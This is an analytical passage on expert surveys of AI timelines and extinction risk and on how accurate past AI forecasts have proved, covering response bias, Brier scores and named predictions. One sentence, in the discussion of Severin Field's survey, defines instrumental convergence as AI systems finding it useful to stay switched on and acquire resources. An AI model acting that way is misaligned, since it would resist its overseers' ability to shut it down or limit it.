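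The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but a small shift in opinion could have caused this, because people answer such questions in round numbers. Suppose 48 respondents in 100 say 10 per cent or more and the other 52 say 5 or less, so that the median is 5. If three people move from 5 to 10, the median becomes 10. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, had already given at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

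Two results from AI Impacts' 2023 survey are inconsistent as probabilities. AI Impacts asked some respondents, chosen at random, about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This can't be more probable than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in any way, which was the general question. Yet the narrower question produced a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 19.4, both higher than for the general one. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine. A third version, which limited the general question to the next 100 years, produced a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 14.4, which is consistent with the results for the general question.

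In a separate question, nearly everyone divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity:

| Effect of HLMI | 2016 median | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, e.g. human extinction | 5% | 5% | 9% |

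(The medians do not add up to 100 because each row may have a different median respondent.) Most researchers are hopeful on balance, but it is not typical to be certain of a very good or very bad outcome. Grace and colleagues found that 68 per cent of researchers in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 per cent of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

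Between 2016 and 2023, the median probability that researchers gave to an extremely good outcome halved, while their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 14 years earlier. This is some evidence against the idea that hope produces early dates. But it compares groups surveyed at two times, and within each group the most hopeful people may still have given the earliest dates. AI Impacts has published the anonymised 2023 answers, so anyone can check whether hope and early dates are linked in that group. A link would not prove that hope produces early dates, because a high opinion of what AI can do could make people both more hopeful and more likely to expect HLMI soon.

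### How fast researchers want AI to go

The ESPAI comes closest to asking about wishes in its question on which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. In 2023, 38 per cent chose a faster rate than the current one, 27 per cent the current rate and 35 per cent a slower one. In 2024, the shares were 34, 29 and 34 per cent, and the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 per cent.

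A third of the researchers surveyed would feel better about humanity's future if their field slowed down, and roughly another third want it to speed up. If researchers simply wanted their field to succeed, we would expect more of them to favor speed. They could still share a bias despite this disagreement, since a person may long for thinking machines and also want them developed carefully.

Support for safety research has grown. In 2016, 47 per cent of researchers surveyed wanted society or the field to give it more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports 68 per cent in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, and the ESPAI found 70 per cent in 2023 and 72 per cent in 2024. Saying that safety should get more priority commits respondents to nothing, and they were less enthusiastic when asked about the value of the work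 itself. In 2023 respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable system with slightly wrong goals will sacrifice whatever its designers left out of those goals. About 86 per cent called this at least a moderately important problem, but only 31 per cent thought work on it today was more valuable than work on other problems in AI, and 30 per cent thought it was less valuable.

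Day to day, most of the researchers worry about things other than extinction. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 83 per cent said the spread of false information over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern. 77 per cent said the same about the manipulation of public opinion, and 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly set goals.

A much smaller survey from October 2026 hints that support for slowing AI has grown since. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40 per cent of them want slower progress on the most powerful models and another 15.7 per cent want a temporary halt. Together they make up over half, compared with a third in the ESPAI of 2024. However, the two surveys asked different questions, and with so few respondents, chance alone could move the Cybernews total by ten points either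 way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), which covers the same survey, reports that 22.3 per cent say artificial general intelligence already exists. Cybernews defined it as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much less demanding standard than HLMI.

### Older surveys and other kinds of expert

Researchers disagreed about the timing and risks of human-level AI long before the field was lucrative. In 1973, the British computer scientist Donald Michie published a poll of 67 colleagues. Asked how long machines would take to reach adult human intelligence, they divided roughly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk was negligible, and most of the others thought it was substantial.

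Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, using an easier definition of HLMI than the ESPAI later did, and 170 people replied. The median respondent's date for an even chance of HLMI fell between 2040 and 2050. Respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at about one in three. One of the four groups had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, so its members already took the idea seriously. One would expect an easier target and keener respondents to produce a date some way before the ESPAI's 2061.

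Surveys conflict on whether AI experts expect more from AI than the public does, as they would if working in the field made people believe in it too readily. In 2017 Toby Walsh found that specialists in AI and robotics thought fewer occupations were at risk of automation than members of the public did, and typically expected human-level machines decades later. LEAP's panel now leans the other way, and Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than LEAP's experts on 71 per cent of the forecasts. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, compared with 10 per cent for the median member of the public. The two studies recruited the public differently and asked about different things, but they make it hard to claim that expertise always pushes forecasts in one direction.

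LEAP's experts are also much more cautious than the heads of the leading AI companies. Running a company that sells AI is therefore a better predictor of a bold forecast than being an expert, though the executives may also know things that the panel doesn't. In the late spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked about longer-run dangers, including the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. According to Insider.gr, Bloomberg considers these polls the best attempt it knows of to forecast such dangers. Bloomberg's own view is that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds are still worrying.

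O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, a larger sample than in any round of the ESPAI, and concentrated on their attitudes. In answer to an open question, 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the ESPAI's 10 per cent median, although the two figures are sometimes treated as contradictory, because researchers can think extinction quite possible and still worry more about something else. Together, the surveys show that few researchers focus on extinction, but most give it more than a negligible probability when they have to choose a number.

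AI Impacts criticises the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues for its 4 per cent response rate, for reporting no effort to measure who didn't respond, and for apparently excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The last criticism is weaker now that AI Impacts has excluded a similar share of its own responses. In its 2024 survey, it removed 472 of 2,052 responses (23 per cent) because it had invited those people by mistake. That was a good reason to remove them, but O'Donovan and colleagues may also have had a good reason for their exclusions.

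In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field tried to find out why they disagree. He found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Most respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and acquire resources. The least worried tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because the arguments persuade people who meet them, or because only worried people look for them, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which.

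*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports Field's later interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities. They disagreed about the risks and timing of AI that does AI research, and about whether it would set off an explosion of progress at all. He chose them for the diversity of their perspectives, so the number who held each view is little guide to opinion in the field. But they work on the subject and had time to explain their reasoning, so if they are as divided as the ESPAI's respondents, hasty answers are not the only cause of the spread in forecasts.

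### Who answers, and who doesn't

A self-selected group can give very different answers from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which the organisers of a talk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same extinction question. Before the talk, the median audience member chose the range from 40 to 60 per cent, compared with the researchers' 5 per cent. Two years of AI progress and some changes to the wording may explain part of that gap, but people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are plainly an unusual sample.

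The worry about the ESPAI is a milder version of this. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results, a commenter objected that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey, which had a 15 per cent response rate. AI Impacts had tried to prevent this by giving the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress" and not mentioning risk. It also compared a paid pilot group with an unpaid group of the same size, then offered everyone $50.

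Respondents rarely skipped a question or left once they had started. The question they skipped most, at 10 per cent, was when machines could do the job of an AI researcher. The question may just be hard, though skipping it could also reflect a reluctance to think about it. Of those who answered anything, 95 per cent reached the last page. AI Impacts calculates that the median answer on extinction would still be 5 per cent even if the 5 per cent who dropped out and another 5 per cent who skipped the last extinction question were the least worried people.

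That leaves the 85 per cent who never answered. The 2023 round gives some idea of how they differ:

- Women took part at about 66 per cent of the overall rate, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They make up only about a tenth of the people invited, so their absence can't shift the totals far.
- People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84 per cent of the overall rate. They expected HLMI earlier and gave a higher median chance of extinction or disempowerment, so a balanced sample would look slightly more alarmed.
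- Authors with more than 1,000 citations took part at 69 per cent of the overall rate, but their views on extremely bad outcomes were close to everyone else's.

Experience in the field seems to matter a little. Among all participants, 57.8 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad effects from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), compared with 48 per cent of those with 20 years or more in their current field. The median estimate in the more experienced group was therefore just below 5 per cent.

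The headline result would be overturned if the 57.8 per cent who gave that answer were 1.4 times as likely to reply as their less worried colleagues. Their true share of the field would then be just under half, and the true median would fall below 5 per cent. A difference of that size is plausible, since men and women differ by more in how readily they take part. Bringing the true median below 1 per cent would require a much larger bias. In 2024 about three quarters of respondents put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 1 per cent or more, and they would have to be three times as likely to reply as everyone else.

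AI Impacts has a better defence against the charge of response bias than arithmetic. It looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, people for whom the subject had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 per cent, so the figure does not come from a crowd of activists. This comparison misses researchers who ignored the invitation because they dismiss the subject, but the invitation was too vague to give most of them much reason to do so. The results may still be modestly biased, but a massive bias is not believable.

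Critics also point to AI Impacts' links with the AI safety community, and the organisation is not neutral. Its blog includes a post on why AI is a "doom-risk". Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably keener to take part. But only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the subject, which is roughly an upper limit on the safety community's share. Even if all of them had given extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 per cent or more and were excluded, about 53 per cent of the remaining respondents would still have done so. In 2022 Grace also sent invitations under various logos, including a well-known safety institute's, and saw no systematic difference in who replied. She calls this an informal trial because she changed other things at the same time. In response to the suggestion that the surveys are meant to please donors, she says that money for such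 work has been easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it.

There is no such reply to the objection that the survey misses the people closest to the technology. According to Portfolio, the 2024 paper itself says that staff of the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. If Anthropic's staff are typical, including more frontier staff would probably make the forecast dates earlier. Their under-representation leaves the ESPAI's respondents less well informed about the newest systems, but also somewhat less self-interested, because they are the people with the most money and pride at stake.

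Another complaint is that researchers have no training in small probabilities and may write 5 per cent when they mean "hardly any". Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that extinction probabilities came out nearly a million times lower in a group that was shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". A cut of that size would turn 5 per cent into about 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that someone who means a tiny number and thinks in whole percentages would write 0 or 1, and that it makes no sense to reinterpret the 5s but not the many 10s and 50s. It adds that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give slightly higher numbers, whereas the complaint implies that they should give lower ones. These are good reasons not to replace 5 per cent with one in millions, but they don't explain why a change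 of format had such a large effect. Until someone repeats the experiment on AI researchers, the exact figure deserves little trust.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Even if every researcher responded, the results could still be skewed by who chose to enter the field.

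### Wishes the surveys do not record

The ESPAI does not ask whether respondents would welcome succession or expect to gain from HLMI themselves. Its categories give human flourishing as an example of "extremely good" and human extinction as an example of "extremely bad", so a respondent who would be content for machines to replace humans has no obvious category to choose.

Some respondents to the 2023 survey may be such people. The mean chance they gave of extinction or severe disempowerment was 16.2 per cent, but the mean chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly was only 9 per cent. If everybody regarded disempowerment as extremely bad, the second figure should be about as high as the first, and probably higher, because respondents to that question were asked to assume that HLMI exists. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* observed that the answers look consistent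 if some respondents think severe disempowerment is good.

The answer format is at least as likely an explanation. People who have to divide 100 per cent among five boxes tend to put something in each, which leaves less for the last one. One could use the published data to count the respondents who gave a higher number for disempowerment than for an extremely bad outcome. That count would set a rough upper limit on how many respondents welcome disempowerment, because it would also include careless answers.

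In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked American AI experts whether AI would benefit or harm them personally. About three quarters expected a benefit, compared with about a quarter of the public. Portfolio notes that in the same survey, 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. The question about personal benefit did not distinguish between kinds of benefit, so the experts could have meant a better salary, a cure for a disease or living forever.

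## How accurate have expert forecasts of AI been?

Many expert forecasts of AI can now be checked because the dates they gave have passed. Some were made in the 1960s and concern machines doing all human work, while others are a few years old and concern exam scores, company revenue or particular jobs. Their errors can also help show whether wishes influenced the forecasts. If researchers wanted thinking machines badly enough to misjudge the evidence, they should repeatedly have expected them too soon.

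### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose three forecasters answer the same ten questions, and five of the ten events happen.

| | Forecasts | What happened | Brier score |
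|---|---|---|---|
| Dev (invented) | 50% on all ten | five of the ten | 0.25 |
| Elena (invented) | 80% on five, 20% on five | four of the first five, one of the others | 0.16 |
| Farid (invented) | 100% on five, 0% on five | four of the first five, one of the others | 0.20 |

Elena's penalty for each 80 per cent forecast is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Her average penalty over the ten questions is 0.16.

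Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Dev and Elena are both perfectly calibrated, since half of the events he gave a 50 per cent chance happened, as did four fifths of those she gave an 80 per cent chance. But Dev's forecasts are useless because he can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. Farid can tell them apart as well as Elena can, but he scores worse because he claims to be certain.

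Few people find these numbers intuitive. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes a Brier Index that the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in March 2026. Coin-flip guessing scores 50 per cent on the index, and perfect foresight scores 100 per cent.

It takes many outcomes to show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because unlikely things sometimes happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, though they were systematically off in some very important areas.

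Forecasts that AI will displace humans have no comparable set of outcomes to be scored against. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Suppose one group puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent and another puts it at 0.38 per cent. Humanity's survival would barely help anyone choose between them, because both groups thought it very likely, and the second gave it only 1.03 times the probability that the first did.

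So far, forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human work can be proved wrong only if they were too early. A prediction that such machines would exist by 1985 has already failed, but a prediction of 2150, even if it is a century too late, can't be shown to be wrong until the machines exist. A list of failed forecasts will therefore contain only those that were too early, whichever way experts tend to err. Forecasts of smaller milestones, such as an exam score by a given year, are better evidence because the results can show that progress was either slower or faster than predicted.

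### Early forecasts of human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 no machine could do the work of a cleaner or a doctor. Slow adoption by firms doesn't explain the error, because the forecast was about what machines would be able to do. In the 1950s Simon and Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

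The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known sceptic of the time, also had a mixed record. He attacked the field in a 1965 paper, and Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge that he was often right and for the right reasons, for example about the trouble computers would have with ambiguity. But he also concluded that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines. He suggested that computers might be near their limits, but they later became better than any human at chess.

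The same paper argues that the usual standards for judging forecasts would have misled people in this case. Dreyfus was an outsider with no relevant expertise who contradicted the people doing the work, so a sensible listener in 1965 would have trusted the insiders. By those standards, the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field, looked like the most reliable estimate of its day, but it was very inaccurate.

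Individual cases like these are easy to cherry-pick. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the middle of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. The dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years.

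They also found a cluster. Of 62 predictions that they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. If the 62 had been spread evenly over the following fifty years, about 12 would have landed in that window, so the excess is real but modest, and Armstrong and Sotala call it weak evidence. One explanation in circulation is self-interested. A date about twenty years off makes the predictor's work seem relevant, yet it arrives too late to embarrass them during their career. (The pair also tested whether predictors put AI at the end of their own lives, and found that they did not.)

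Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and Armstrong and Sotala noticed an "uncanny similarity" between their time spans and those of the rest. The similarity is less informative than it seems, because the failed predictions were bound to have fairly short time spans. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could only have failed by 2012 if it gave a date within 42 years.

The best-known result of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, that experts predicted much the same dates as everyone else, came from a mistake. The result had suggested that expertise added nothing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. It did have a column for how each person reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. That label appeared on 62 predictions, the same number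 the paper had counted as coming from experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

The label roughly meant that a prediction rested on an expert's unexplained intuition. An expert who gave an argument therefore landed among the non-experts, and a journalist who relied on expert opinion could land among the experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared on both sides. Armstrong then regrouped an edited version of the data by what the predictors did for a living:

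| Predictors | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, as Armstrong says, but the groups do differ. People who work on artificial general intelligence expect it soonest, which could again reflect either hope or who chooses to enter the field. The correction removes the evidence that experts' forecasts are no different from anyone else's, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate, since almost none of these dates can be checked for being both too early and too late.

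There is still good reason to expect these forecasts to be inaccurate. Armstrong and Sotala reviewed research on expert judgement and found that it works best on repeated tasks with quick feedback. People who predict when human-level AI will arrive do so only a few times in a career and usually learn nothing from the result. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are much better at estimating how long hard work will take than how long it will take to have a new idea, and that few predictors had shown that AI needed only hard work.

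### Who grades the forecasts

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist with strong personal hopes for the technology, made an unusually large number of predictions that can be checked. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 in detail. Armstrong and colleagues split the description into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments in total. The volunteers allowed two extra years, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011.

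One group of volunteers rated 27 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 true, 15 per cent weakly true, 14 per cent weakly false and 32 per cent false, and couldn't classify the rest. A second group, working without randomisation, was harsher and rated 57 per cent false or weakly false. Armstrong and colleagues consider the first group's total of 42 per cent true or weakly true impressive, because many of the predictions were specific and far from obvious ten years earlier. When Kurzweil wrongly predicted that a technology would be in common use by 2009, it generally arrived later or not at all.

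Kurzweil scored 102 out of 108 (94 per cent) in one assessment he commissioned and 127 out of 147 (86 per cent) in another. He and the researchers divided the predictions up differently, so their totals differ, but that can't plausibly explain a gap of over forty points. He had projected the growth of computing power rather well, but he then graded his own predictions far too generously. A forecaster who does this learns little from mistakes, so Armstrong and colleagues advise giving more weight to his model than to his judgement.

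Outside graders' results also depend on which forecasts they choose and how strictly they grade them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions and counts one success among the five it has settled. The site selects the "loudest" predictions, and bold predictions get attention, so we would expect a low success rate even if most AI forecasts were sound. One of the four failures is the prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and a more generous grader might accept that some did.

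### Radiologists and office juniors

Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, also failed. In 2016 he told an audience that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do the job better within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Both deadlines have passed or nearly passed, and demand for radiologists has grown. According to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and average pay was 48 per cent above its 2015 level. Mousa also cites a study in which radiologists spent only about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors.

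Hinton later told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He was less wrong about that, since software can now match radiologists at spotting some conditions on some kinds of scan. But he was giving career advice, which depends on what happens to the whole occupation. Radiology remained a well-paid job with a shortage of applicants, so his forecast was much too early for people choosing a career in 2016.

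In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Going by the July 2026 statement from Anthropic's head of economics, this did not happen within the first year. The five-year period ends in 2030, but even if the predicted changes haven't happened by then, that would not strictly refute Amodei, because he said only that they "could".

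There are some early signs of replacement among young workers, where one would look for them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) found in payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people with a year's experience or less make up about 7 per cent of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, compared with 15 per cent in 2019 and 2023.

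Some of the institute's panelists blamed AI for the decline, while others blamed the wider economy. Whatever the cause, a smaller share of junior hires at fifteen firms is far less severe than the loss of half of all junior jobs. The median expert on the panel expects the share to stay near 7 per cent until 2040, which implies that most of the decline has already happened. If Amodei is right, that forecast will prove too optimistic by 2030.

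### Milestones from the 2016 survey

The first ESPAI, in 2016, asked researchers about dozens of narrower milestones as well as HLMI. In 2023 Patrick Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the median forecasts of these milestones, slightly better than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50 per cent. He judged that the researchers had expected nine milestones by then and that ten had happened. The score worsened to 0.26 when he moved all the forecasts later by a factor of 1.5, and to 0.29 when he moved them earlier by the same factor. As a group, the researchers had the overall pace about right for the first six or seven years.

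Some individual forecasts were far off, in both directions, which the average does not show. Researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, which was too early. They did not expect AI to match the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, until about 2050, but AI systems did so by the end of 2025. Levermore scored the survey before most of the recent progress in mathematics, so he would probably judge it less accurate today, and the errors would lean more towards predicting progress too late.

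### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT is the most careful attempt so far to collect long-run and short-run forecasts from the same people. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and experts predict events related to AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to Hadshar, participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. They could win prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy.

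The two groups ended far apart on AI:

| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Much of the gap between experts and superforecasters remains when both assume that powerful AI will arrive by the same date. In a follow-up survey, participants re-estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070. The experts' median was 6 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent. The experts' estimate was therefore six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times in the same respondents' original estimates.

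Neither group was a neutral sample. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the institute's report as saying that about 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Another reader points out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been the ones who cared most.

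By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
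| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. A single advance in language models lies behind all four outcomes, so it would be harsh to count them as separate failures. But both groups greatly underestimated AI progress.

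The superforecasters also underestimated the resources that would go into AI. Their forecasts of how much computing power a dollar would buy, and of how much the most expensive training run would cost by 2024, had already proved wrong when *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* appeared. Their longer-term forecasts fit together poorly. They gave a 3.75 per cent chance that AI would make the world economy grow by more than 15 per cent in a year by 2070. When the institute put their own forecasts of costs and spending into Ajeya Cotra's model, the model gave about 35 per cent. They may have distrusted the model, or they may not have worked out what their own forecasts implied.

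### Forecasts for 2025 and after

The people who entered an AI Digest survey at the end of 2024 were much more enthusiastic or alarmed about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 forecasters, most with some background in AI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that it would turn out extremely badly. If enthusiasm or alarm makes people overestimate AI, these forecasters should have overestimated it.

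| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to software) | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | too low |
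| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | too low |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | too high |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though some were too high and others too low. The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because it started from a figure that was some months old. Even from the right starting point, people who expected revenue to double or triple would have predicted at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. In a self-assessment published by Planned Obsolescence, one forecaster also reported being somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

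Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as giving every outcome a 50 per cent chance, though three decisions by one company are a tiny sample.

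LEAP's experts are more restrained, and an early result suggests that they are still too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, so the final result for 2026 can't be lower than that. One reader objected that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 points. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the leading models before it had solved one each, but three different problems between them. This makes the advance look smaller, but the forecast was still too cautious, because it put the same score four years later.

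The panel has since begun to correct its error. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Good forecasters often change their minds, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A panel that keeps revising upwards probably started too low and may still be too low.

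*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, though most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The scenario had the best AI scoring 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but according to Epoch AI the best score was still 80.9 per cent at the end of the year. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, events that the scenario puts at the end of 2027 would happen in about the middle of 2029. The project graded its own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but its grading is more credible because it used published scores and reported a poor result.

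### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust?

The XPT was partly designed to find out whether the people who forecast 2025 accurately are also the ones to believe about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants and the least accurate quarter gave similar estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

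One reason is that participants differed little in skill. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and individuals generally failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change. They did easily beat educated members of the public, and taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Many of the questions were also about hydrogen, carbon capture or weapons, and accuracy on those is weak evidence of how well someone understands AI.

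Short-run forecasts may not show who is right about the long run, because people who disagree about 2100 may agree about next year. According to the tournament's report, as quoted by a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people expect the same test scores in 2025, the scores can't show which of them is right about extinction. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. Some people who expect a long wait for HLMI think progress on tests will be slow, while others expect fast progress on tests but think it will matter less than it seems.

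Forecasters with strong records also disagree with each other, so a good reputation isn't enough to show whose forecast is right. Samotsvety, a small group with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The XPT's superforecasters gave 2.13 per cent to AI killing a tenth of humanity. A takeover could happen without killing anyone, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the different definitions probably don't explain all of the twelvefold difference.

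Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked yet, so the XPT rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, which isn't the same as predicting the future accurately. Those who predicted other participants best gave lower risks. Among the AI experts, the top fifth (five people) had a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 per cent for all the AI experts. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have often discussed forecasts together.

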